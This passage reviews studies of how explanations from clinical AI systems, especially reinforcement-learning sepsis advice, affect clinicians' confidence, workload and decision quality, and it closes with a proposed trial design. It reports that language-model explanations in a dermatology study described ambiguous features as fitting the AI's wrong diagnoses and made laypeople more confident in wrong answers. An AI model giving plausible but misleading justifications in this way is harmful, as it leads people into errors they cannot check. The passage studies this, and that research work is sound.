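|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Estimates that agreed with the AI | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The AI's estimate made clinicians much more accurate. When the researchers added the explanation, the only significant change in the table was a 0.06-point rise in confidence (p = 0.014), equivalent to about 39 of the 650 ratings going up by one point. Nicolson and colleagues accept that some participants may have been more confident because they were doing the task for the third time. A comparison group that repeated the task without an explanation would have shown how much of the rise was due to practice.

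The explanation's effect on individual clinicians' accuracy ranged from a 7.1-day improvement to a 4.6-day decline. Four of the ten clinicians did worse with the explanation, two of them by more than four days. One of these two wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its estimates. Ignoring the estimates hurt this clinician's accuracy, because the AI's own average error was only 9.4 days.

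Clinicians who rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve their estimates (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error). This conflicts with the two sepsis studies in which usefulness ratings were unrelated to behavior. The sample was only ten people, but the result suggests that clinicians can sometimes tell whether an explanation is helping them. Neither experience nor prior opinions of AI predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used either to choose suitable users in advance.

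The clinicians who found the explanations helpful also shifted their confidence ratings from the middle of the scale towards 2 and 4. Nicolson and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the clinicians were calibrating their confidence. If so, the explanations had a benefit that the average rating does not show. But the researchers do not report whether estimates rated 4 were more accurate than those rated 2, so the clinicians may just have become more decisive about their ratings.

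Nicolson and colleagues also propose a way to judge reliance when advice is a number. If the AI's estimate is closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, the clinician should move toward it. Otherwise, any move toward it counts as overreliance. By this definition, clinicians relied on the AI appropriately in 66% of cases when they saw only its estimate and 69% when they also saw the explanation, but the difference was not significant.

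This definition avoids having to decide how close an estimate must be to count as correct, but it can count a good decision as overreliance. Suppose a fetus is 200 days old, a clinician first estimates 190, and the AI's estimate is 215. The AI's estimate is further from the truth, so a clinician who moves to exactly 200 counts as having overrelied on it. Researchers who use the definition should also report the final error, as Nicolson and colleagues do.

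### Doctors and the public

Explanations may make some people's confidence more justified and other people's less so. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 members of the public to decide whether images showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and 153 primary care doctors to name the disease in images of various skin conditions. Each person saw 12 images. The AI was wrong about two of the images for the public and about 2.5 on average for the doctors.

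The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's answer alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the image, similar past images, or a written explanation from a language model. The written explanation had the largest effects on the public.

| Change in the public's accuracy | AI's answer alone | With written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
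| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| Overall | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

The written explanation looks best overall only because the AI was right about ten of 12 images. It added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted a further 6.5 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, the written explanation would do more harm than good with any AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

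When the AI was wrong, the written explanation also made the public's confidence match their accuracy less closely (p < 0.001). Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which covers the version published in *Nature Medicine*, reports that these explanations often made people more confident in wrong answers. The language model rarely invented skin features, but more often described ambiguous ones as if they fit the AI's diagnosis, such as calling a harmless but unusual mole asymmetrical. People without medical training had no way to dispute these descriptions.

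The doctors' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had written explanations (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08; p = 0.018 for the difference). Xu and colleagues suggest that the doctors were wary of the language model and so thought harder about what it wrote. However, the p-value for the higher correlation (0.010) implies only about 26 data points, far fewer than the number of diagnoses, so the researchers were probably comparing doctors with one another. If so, the more confident doctors were more often right, but an individual doctor may have been no surer of right diagnoses than of wrong ones.

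Written explanations raised the doctors' confidence the most. They raised accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points for the AI's answer alone, though this difference was not significant. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would have dismissed written explanations and missed their effect on confidence.

Xu and colleagues also describe the doctors as resilient because wrong advice barely reduced their accuracy. But the doctors' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases before they saw the AI's advice, so their accuracy could not fall much. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another would have looked just as resilient. With the AI, the doctors' first choice was right about a third of the time, although the AI was right about four fifths of the time, so they also failed to follow much of its correct advice.

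Better evidence that training helps comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors. More of the students than the doctors were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right (p = 0.037). Some doctors were deferential too, and the proportion was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer with a written explanation before giving their own than when they committed to a diagnosis first. This adds to the concern about the simulated intensive care study, where every physician chose a dose first.

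### Trust without influence

An explanation can increase clinicians' trust without changing what they do. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) asked 32 physicians in Vienna to estimate the chance of survival for 59 critically ill patients from their records. The physicians then saw a computed estimate and revised their own. They believed the advice came from two AI systems, one of which explained its estimates. Both actually gave the same predetermined figure, and the "explanation" was a chart of real and fictional factors with randomly generated values.

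The weight of advice was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.115). When the researchers asked months later how much the physicians had trusted each system, the median was 7 out of 10 for the one with the chart and 4 for the one without it (p = 0.007). Physicians remembered trusting the system with the chart much more, even though the chart was meaningless and they had not followed the advice more closely, so a developer who relied on trust ratings would have kept the chart.

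The physicians ignored the advice in 30% of cases. In the rest, the median weight they gave it was 0.5, meaning they typically moved their estimates halfway toward the AI's. The experiment measured estimates of survival, not treatment choices, but its participants were critical care physicians working under time pressure, much like those who would use a sepsis system.

Explanations in clinical language can increase clinicians' acceptance of AI advice, according to *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025). The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products. In six vignettes, a decision support system gave them its result alone, its result with a SHAP chart, or a clinical explanation. They accepted its advice significantly more with the clinical explanation than with either of the others. Those who accepted it more also reported more trust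 and satisfaction and found the system more usable.

This is a good reason to doubt that a SHAP chart, the only explanation many developers offer, is enough. But an explanation that sounds like it came from a colleague might also make doctors more likely to accept bad advice.

Explanations often add little accuracy beyond the AI's answer. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that influenced it, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The reviewers judged only eight studies, about 16% of those they assessed, to have a low risk of bias.

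### An explanation that revealed the fault

An earlier experiment, unlike the simulated intensive care study, tested explanations that could expose bad advice. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) gave hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

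The clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a standard AI model and its explanations than without AI. When the researchers had deliberately biased the model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent this drop. The explanations explicitly showed that the biased model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

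This is a serious problem for the argument that explanations protect patients by giving clinicians something to check, because on average the clinicians did not use the evidence of a fault that they were shown. They may not have understood the explanation, or they may have assumed that the AI had found a pattern they couldn't see. The researchers collected the data in 2022 and early 2023, before language models could write explanations for this kind of tool. A plain sentence such as "this prediction is based mainly on bone density" might have worked better, but the results of the skin experiment suggest that a language model might instead have given a plausible reason for the wrong diagnosis.

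### Insulin doses

Insulin dosing is closer to sepsis treatment because the AI recommends a dose. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation for a deep-learning model that predicts how much insulin a hospital patient with type 2 diabetes needs. With the explanation system, junior clinicians chose doses significantly more accurately and senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed, but both groups became more confident.

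For the juniors, greater confidence accompanied better decisions. For the seniors, it was justified only if they had been underconfident before.

The explanation extends SHAP by showing how measurements work in combination. In the earlier SHAP example, the combined effect of low blood pressure and high lactate was 10 points larger than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP divides those 10 points between the two measurements. The method that He and colleagues used lists the 10 points separately as an interaction, which is closer to how a doctor would think.

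The researchers then revised the explanations with the help of three medical experts. In simplified form, the software chooses the explanation that minimizes

mismatch with the model + λ × conflict with medical rules

where λ sets how strongly the medical rules count. The experts and engineers repeated this process until the explanations agreed with medical common sense.

The rules made the explanations easier for doctors to accept, and experts judged more of their contents to be correct, but the rules didn't change the model that chose the dose. For example, if the model recommends more insulin because a blood test is missing from the record, a doctor should know that. A rule against listing missing tests would remove this reason from the explanation and leave a more sensible-looking one in its place. The more the developers favor plausibility over accuracy, the less the explanation helps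 doctors spot a bad recommendation.

### What carries over to sepsis

The table compares the results. Where the researchers measured trust or reliance instead of confidence or decision quality, it says so.

| Study | Participants | Explanation | Load | Confidence | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 22 general practitioners | Four layouts of the same evidence | Lowest with decision tree, highest with flowchart | Trust only: highest with highlighted text | No significant difference |
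| Rezaeian and colleagues | 28 breast cancer professionals | Probabilities and tumor outlines | Mental demand unchanged, stress higher in one round | Trust only: lower when the AI was unsure | Small fall, with doubtful figures |
| Singh and colleagues | 70 members of the public | What an RL robot expected to see | Lower, with no change in time | Trust only: higher | Found the fault 65% of the time, against 27% |
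| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 clinicians | Matching parts of past scans | – | 0.06 points higher out of 5 | No significant change on average, four of ten worse |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 members of the public | Written by a language model | – | Matched accuracy less well when the AI was wrong | Better when the AI was right, worse when it was wrong |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care doctors | Written by a language model | – | Matched accuracy better | No significant difference from the AI's answer alone |
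| Laxar and colleagues | 32 critical care physicians | Chart with random values | – | Trust only: higher in memory | Reliance only: no significant change |
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | 63 surgeons and physicians | SHAP chart or clinical explanation | – | Trust only: rose with acceptance | Acceptance only: highest with clinical explanation |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Evidence the AI relied on | – | – | Did not prevent harm from a biased AI |
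| He and colleagues | Junior and senior clinicians | Combined effects of measurements, edited by experts | – | Higher in both groups | Better for juniors, little change for seniors |

No row contains results for both cognitive load and decision confidence, so these studies can't show whether an explanation that is easier to use also makes clinicians more confident, or whether the clinicians who find it easiest are the ones who become overconfident.

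The effect of layout on load is the result most likely to apply to RL treatment advice, because a crowded flowchart takes effort to follow whether it is about lung disease or vasopressors. The decision tree's advantage may not apply. Diagnosis often means ruling out diseases one at a time, which a tree shows naturally, but the AI Clinician compares the estimated future value of 25 dose combinations. A tree would misrepresent that comparison as a series of yes-or-no questions.

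Clinicians probably also move partway toward an AI's number when it recommends a treatment, with or without an explanation. The physicians in Vienna did so when estimating survival, and in the written sepsis cases Nagendran and colleagues found that explanations did not change how far doses moved. Averaging two estimates of a fetus's age usually reduces the error, but a dose halfway between a physician's plan and the AI's may suit neither plan, for example if it adds enough fluid to strain the lungs but not enough to raise the blood pressure.

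Doctors' better-justified confidence in the skin experiment is less likely to carry over to treatment advice. A doctor who reads that a rash has a certain shape can look at the image and disagree, but an intensive care physician can't check a forecast this way. Unless the dose is extreme, the physician may be in much the same position as the members of the public, who read a fluent reason and couldn't test it.

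The effect of an explanation also depends on how often the AI is right. Written explanations helped the public because the skin AI was right about five times out of six. In the 2026 sepsis experiment, always following the single recommendation would have led to a top-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a treatment can be reasonable without being top-rated. Still, an explanation that makes people follow all advice more closely is much riskier with a system like the sepsis AI.

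Displaying the AI's certainty would be harder to justify for sepsis treatment than for diagnosis. Developers can adjust a diagnostic AI's certainty to match how often it is right, but nobody can do this for "90% sure that this is the best dose". Physicians would probably still react to the number, as the breast cancer professionals did when the AI was unsure.

Clinicians also have fewer chances to correct unjustified confidence when treating sepsis than in some other work. A radiologist can learn from a biopsy that a confident diagnosis was wrong. A doctor who gives too much insulin will often see the patient's blood glucose fall too low within hours. But if a physician raises a vasopressor dose on the AI's advice and the patient dies three days later, the physician may never find out whether the dose caused the death.

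## Evidence from hospital use and what regulators require

Researchers could test whether RL advice helps patients by randomly assigning thousands of them to treatment with or without it. Nobody appears to have published such a trial for sepsis, although clinicians keep asking for one. Raszke (2026) reviewed studies of AI decision support, including for sepsis, and found that most had only analyzed past records. *From Protocols to Phenotypes* similarly reports that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

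### The AI Clinician on the ward

Imperial College London planned to bring the AI Clinician into hospitals in two steps. In the first, called "shadow mode", the software would produce recommendations for current patients, but the doctors treating them wouldn't see the advice. *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, Imperial's registration for the shadow-mode study, describes a plan to include 15 patients in two NHS trusts. Off-duty senior intensive care doctors would review the patients' data, with identities masked, alongside the advice.

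A shadow study is a safe way to check whether software trained on Boston records can read those of a modern British hospital. But it is a poor way to measure cognitive load, because the off-duty doctor taking part isn't responsible for the patient and has no other patients to look after.

In the second step, doctors would use the system in real time. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes dedicated bedside computers in four intensive care units, three in Imperial's trust and one at University College London Hospitals. The planned enrollment is 64, but the entry lists both clinicians and patients as participants, so there may be fewer than 64 patients. Nurses would test the system in later studies.

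Imperial College London expected to finish the bedside study in June 2023, but last updated its registration that February and appears to have published no results. The descriptions of the two studies cover feasibility, safety and acceptability to clinicians, but not cognitive load or decision confidence.

Even a completed bedside study of this size could not show whether the advice saves lives. When registering the shadow study, the team estimated that the AI could reduce mortality by 10% in relative terms. (The original off-policy estimates implied a far larger reduction.) Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, put 90-day mortality among such patients at about 20%, so a 10% reduction would bring it to 18%. By the usual standards, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need

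n = 7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82) ÷ (0.20 − 0.18)² ≈ 6,000

patients in each group, or 12,000 in total. This is a large part of the appeal of measuring load and confidence, since an experiment with a few dozen clinicians can detect a moderate difference in either.

RL dosing has reached patients in diabetes care, where results come sooner. In a proof-of-concept trial that Wang and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes received insulin doses guided by an RL system. Their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The trial had no comparison group, and glucose often falls when hospital staff adjust insulin closely, so we can't credit the improvement to RL alone. Glucose, the main outcome, also doesn't measure how much effort the advice took to use or whether doctors were right to be confident in it.

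### A persuasive result about vasopressin

Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add a second drug, vasopressin, but nobody knows exactly when they should. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent RL study in sepsis, addressed this question, which is narrower than the one the AI Clinician's developers studied. The researchers trained a model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, then compared its decisions with those of clinicians treating 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

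| | Clinicians | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (mcg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when clinicians' decisions matched the model's (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The researchers adjusted for many differences between patients, but the records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess.

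To judge how much such gaps could matter, they calculated an E-value, the strength of the links an unrecorded factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the result away. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the calculation first converts the odds ratio to an approximate risk ratio, √(1 ÷ 0.81) = 1.11. Then

E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

To explain the result fully, an unrecorded factor would therefore have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome by a risk ratio of about 1.46 each. For the weaker end of the confidence interval, 0.91, the same calculation gives only 1.27. Prompt treatment of the infection's source could plausibly have an effect of that size.

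The result also depended on how the researchers built the model. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a clinician's critique, the model lost 20 points if a patient died and gained one for each hour of survival in intensive care, plus extra points for improvements such as lower lactate. Without the extras, a patient well enough to move to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scored 24, the same as a patient who died after 44 hours (44 − 20 = 24). When Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted the parts of the reward equally, or used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, the results were no longer significant.

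A SHAP analysis explains the model's advice by ranking its features. The four most important are time since shock began, organ failure score, norepinephrine dose and lactate. Physicians can see from this which features influence the model's advice, but not the norepinephrine dose at which it would recommend starting vasopressin, so they can't read its rule as they would read a guideline.

The researchers compared the model with three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 mcg/kg/min. All three were associated with higher odds of death than clinicians' own decisions. But 0.7 is nearly twice the median norepinephrine dose at which clinicians started vasopressin, and another rule required waiting more than 12 hours. A simple rule that started vasopressin early, as the model did, would have been a more useful test, because if it had done as well as the model,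 doctors would not have needed a model they couldn't interpret.

The study provides no evidence about cognitive load or decision confidence because no clinician used the model in it. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, notes the large gap between the model's decisions and clinicians' behavior, and warns that doctors may not adopt a model that conflicts with their intuition. A developer could try to overcome this reluctance with explanations, but if an explanation had persuaded clinicians to follow the model completely, they would have given vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients.

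It now seems doubtful that starting vasopressin earlier would have helped those patients. In November 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reported a randomized trial, also published in *JAMA*, in which earlier vasopressin improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. This is probably Intermountain Health's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, which compares recommendations to start the drug at a lower or a higher threshold. The trial tested timing, not the RL model, which might still be good at identifying the patients who benefit. But the main practical message doctors took from OVISS was to use vasopressin earlier and more often.

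In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, the critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah cautioned that OVISS had not shown RL to be better than clinicians at deciding when to start vasopressin, but she still concluded that "outcomes are better when vasopressin is started earlier". If experienced readers of research can draw that conclusion from a full paper, a physician with two minutes at the bedside will find it harder to doubt a display showing "predicted mortality: 3 points lower".

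The same caution applies to newer systems. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) discusses an RL system for ventilator settings that its developers published in October 2026. Patients whose care more closely matched the system's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in a Korean hospital and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic, but nobody had assigned them to care guided by the system. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends treating most such outputs as hypotheses to test, which seems right given the vasopressin trial.

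### Training the AI Clinician to avoid hazards

A developer can check for dangerous advice before a trial. In 2022, Festor and colleagues applied a method from safety engineering to the AI Clinician. They defined four hazards, too little or too much of each treatment, and counted how often clinicians in the MIMIC-III records made each of these decisions when a patient was at risk.

| Hazard | Share of at-risk decisions by clinicians |
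|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 54% |
| High blood pressure, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 3% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, but no fluid | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and more than 10 liters of excess fluid, with high central venous pressure, but the maximum fluid dose | 37% |

The original AI Clinician chose these options less often than clinicians did, although the difference for the third hazard was not significant. The comparison probably makes clinicians look worse than they were. Patients whose very low blood pressure was left untreated tended to have less organ failure, so their clinicians may have decided to tolerate the low pressure. Some patients may also have been near the end of life, although the researchers tried to exclude them.

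The researchers then subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a decision matched one of the hazards, and retrained the model. If the original model assigned a value of 60 to leaving a patient untreated and 45 to giving a vasopressor, the penalty would reduce the first value to 30, and the model would recommend the vasopressor. If the vasopressor's value were only 25, the model would still recommend no treatment.

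Retraining the model with a penalty for hazardous decisions had a modest effect. Clinicians made about 22 hazardous decisions per 1,000, while the original model recommended 20 and the retrained model 19. Festor and colleagues correctly report that the retrained model's rate was 12% lower than the clinicians', but the model still recommended 18,929 hazardous decisions.

They also conclude that the change reduced performance only slightly, since the policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for clinicians. Those figures are hard to believe. If survival and death still counted as +100 and −100, the figures would mean that half the patients died under clinicians' care and almost none would have died under the AI's policy.

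Since simple thresholds define all four hazards, the software could instead check each recommendation and block any that met them. But a few of the blocked recommendations may be right for an unusual patient. For example, doctors sometimes deliberately raise blood pressure after bleeding around the brain. A warning such as "This is the maximum vasopressor dose, and the patient's blood pressure is already high" might therefore work better than a block. Unlike the explanations in the Imperial simulation, which were identical for safe and unsafe doses, this warning would appear only when a recommendation met a hazard threshold.

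Festor and colleagues used only records, so they measured neither cognitive load nor decision confidence. They say the system still needs testing with bedside staff, whose willingness to act on its advice may depend on the quality of its explanations. The list of four hazards also leaves out many others, such as giving a large dose of fluid to a patient with heart failure.

### Lower workload in mental health services

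Researchers have also measured workload in everyday care for a different kind of AI tool, one that does not use RL or recommend doses. In *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 131 practitioners in nine NHS talking therapy services. Some patients had answered questions from a chatbot called Limbic Access before their first appointment, and it gave the practitioner a summary of their symptoms, risks and likely diagnoses. Other patients had come to the services by telephone, through their family doctor or by another route.

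On a scale from 0 to 6, practitioners rated their workload at 3.5 for assessments with the AI summary and 3.9 for those without it. The questions came from the NASA-TLX but excluded physical demand, and the scores were unweighted. Mental demand, time pressure and negative feelings were significantly lower with the summary, but effort and perceived success did not differ significantly.

The design makes it hard to attribute the difference to the AI. Each practitioner filled in one questionnaire about the previous 30 days, so the scores depend on memory. They all answered the questions about AI-supported assessments first. Patients were not randomly assigned to the chatbot, and those who chose it may have been younger or had simpler problems. A well-designed form without AI might also have reduced workload, since without the chatbot, practitioners often started with little more than a patient's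 basic details and a few unstructured notes.

The researchers' affiliations include Limbic, the company that makes the tool. This doesn't make the results wrong, and Mircea and colleagues are open about most of the weaknesses above. But their abstract is more favorable than their detailed results. They write in the abstract that a heavier caseload magnified the benefits for wellbeing, performance and cognitive load, whereas caseload had a significant effect only on performance.

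"Performance" here means how easy practitioners found tasks such as identifying a diagnosis, not whether the diagnosis was correct. One of the survey's six wellbeing questions was about practitioners' confidence in their assessments, which was higher with the AI summary. Without a measure of accuracy, it is unclear whether that confidence was justified. The study is reasonable evidence that staff like having more information before an appointment, but it doesn't rule out that they also checked less of it with the patient.

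### What a single session misses

Clinicians may also perform worse without AI after months of working with it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers, before and after the centers introduced AI to help find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterward.

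This was an observational study, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed during it. Still, it is an early warning of lost skill, which a half-hour experiment could not provide. If physicians who rely on an AI for vasopressor doses become worse at choosing them, their NASA-TLX scores might keep improving because they are doing less of the thinking. The loss would show only when the system failed or gave dangerous advice, and the physicians would then be less able to notice the problem.

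### What the rules ask of clinicians

Regulators rely heavily on clinicians to catch an AI's mistakes. Habli and colleagues, writing about the AI Clinician, argue that this leaves clinicians with two poor options. They can take the time to form their own opinion, in which case the advice adds little, or they can accept the advice without doing so and be responsible for a decision they neither controlled nor understood.

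In practice, a physician can compromise by forming a quick opinion and looking closely only when the AI disagrees, which would save some effort and catch some mistakes. This fails when both overlook the same thing. Habli and colleagues give the example of fluid losses that the electronic record can't capture, which could lead the AI to recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. A physician relying on the same record might miss the problem, although one at the bedside would notice it.

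The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must certify the device, which is almost certainly the case for software that recommends vasopressor doses. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and override them. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign this oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.

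Neither article requires anyone to measure cognitive load or decision confidence. A developer might try to satisfy the wording on automation bias with a warning and some training, but awareness of a bias may not prevent it. Similarly, explanations did not protect clinicians from the biased AI that Jabbour and colleagues tested.

US law addresses more directly whether clinicians can check the advice. It exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if the software lets health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration advised developers to describe in plain language the data and methods behind the advice. It also said that software for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption, because clinicians may not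 have time for a proper review. The agency relaxed parts of the guidance in January 2026, but the independent review condition comes from an act of Congress.

An RL system for septic shock would have difficulty meeting that condition, because the doses it recommends depend on a forecast that a physician can't check independently, especially while a patient's blood pressure is falling.

DECIDE-AI, the guidance closest to this subject, is a reporting guideline rather than a law. An international group of experts published it in 2022 for early studies of AI decision support in live clinical settings, such as the planned bedside study of the AI Clinician. It asks researchers to describe how they studied human factors and who the users were, and to report the tool's usability, how often users departed from the AI's recommendations, and why. A workload questionnaire would be a natural way to meet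 part of this, but the guideline doesn't require one. The reasons for departures are probably more valuable than workload scores, because they can show whether clinicians rejected advice that was actually dangerous.

There is also little evidence that measuring load or confidence affects whether clinicians adopt a tool. None of the experiments on treatment advice followed clinicians to see whether those who reported less effort or more confidence kept using the system. The mental health survey comes closest, since practitioners who had the AI summary for more of their patients reported a larger reduction in workload. But the summary was available only if the patient had used the chatbot, so its use depended largely on how patients contacted the service rather than on whether practitioners chose to adopt it.

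## How to design a study that tests safety as well as ease of use

To test whether an explanation is both easy to use and safe, researchers need to measure cognitive load, decision confidence and decision quality in the same clinicians. Hardly any studies have done this. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 82 studies in which people, mostly with medical training, tried out explanations from a working AI model. Only three involved reinforcement learning.

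| What researchers measured | Studies (of 82) |
|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 |
| Trust | 30 |
| Task performance | 23 |
| Decision confidence | 22 |
| Cognitive load | 20 (5 with the NASA-TLX) |
| Willingness to hand control to the AI | 2 |

Going by the review's lists of references, only three of the studies measured both load and confidence, and none of the three measured task performance.

The review also has no category for whether users rejected wrong advice. The closest category is "explanation power", which covers whether an explanation gets users to accept the AI's prediction. Researchers examined it in 15 studies. An explanation that led doctors to accept a dangerous dose would score well on this. The review may slightly understate how often researchers test whether users reject wrong advice, because the reviewers excluded studies with a simulated AI. That rule would have excluded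 the Imperial simulation, where researchers wrote the unsafe doses themselves.

### Testing what people can do with an explanation

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers rely too much on asking people whether they understand an explanation or feel confident. They would rather test whether people who have seen an explanation can predict the RL system's next action, pick its goal from a list, or say what would have to change for it to act differently. They also suggest comparing each explanation with no explanation, and recording how long people take as a rough substitute for cognitive load, though they warn that this is very noisy.

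Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tried the goal question on 100 members of the public in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They had trained RL systems to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. Participants saw an explanation and chose the goal they thought it revealed. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

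| Explanation | Correct | Rated ease (1 to 5) | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 60.3% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 35.5% |
| Written description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 20.8% |
| Image showing what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 2.72 | 24.4% |

People found the reward forecast the hardest to use, but they did better with it than with either explanation of the next action. A developer who ranked these explanations by ease would have put the written description second. But people's most confident answers with that description were right less often than guesses would have been, although there were only 48 such answers.

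However, a doctor who can predict an AI's advice may still be unable to judge it. For example, a doctor might correctly predict that a sepsis system will recommend no treatment for the sickest patients and still not know whether to follow that recommendation. Gyevnar and Towers call an explanation's ability to change behavior "actionability", but behavior can change for the worse. For treatment advice, the main test should therefore be the quality of the doctor's final decision.

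### Six versions of each case

The trial can use the six-way design from *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. The table gives an invented example of each version for the 76-year-old woman, assuming she was already receiving norepinephrine.

| | Safe advice: raise norepinephrine slightly | Unsafe advice: stop norepinephrine, give no fluid |
|---|---|---|
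| Good explanation | 31 of the 100 most similar patients received this treatment. Their blood pressure was like hers. | 2 of the 100 most similar patients received this treatment. Both had much higher blood pressure. |
| Poor explanation | Her sodium and temperature are typical of her group. | Her sodium and temperature are typical of her group. |
| No explanation | Dose only | Dose only |

The good explanation gives the doctor a reason to doubt the unsafe advice, while the poor one is the same whatever the AI recommends. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports an experiment with clinicians and a non-RL system in which explanations were more useful when they were correct for correct advice and wrong for wrong advice. Written explanations also led to severe overreliance. Researchers could therefore add a fluent but misleading explanation to the trial, though they would need more doctors to test it.

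The unsafe advice should preferably come from the RL model's own mistakes, which are plentiful. Even the retrained AI Clinician recommended thousands of hazardous decisions for patients in old records. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied how 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in images. They used a working model to see how people respond to realistic errors instead of invented ones. Real errors would also come with real explanations, and some would be moderate enough for an explanation to make a difference.

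Each doctor should see only one type of explanation, because a doctor who has caught one misleading chart may distrust the next. But every doctor should see both safe and unsafe advice, for example four safe cases and two unsafe ones, in random order. Each patient should appear with safe advice for some doctors and unsafe advice for others, so that a difficult patient doesn't make one kind of advice look worse.

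For each case:

1. The doctor chooses doses of fluid and vasopressor and estimates the chance, from 0 to 100%, that an expert panel would find them acceptable.
2. The screen shows the AI's advice, with or without an explanation.
3. The doctor makes a final choice and estimates the chance again.
4. The doctor completes the NASA-TLX for that case. The software records how long the doctor took before and after the advice appeared.

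In a seventh case, the doctor should reconsider without any advice, as a comparison.

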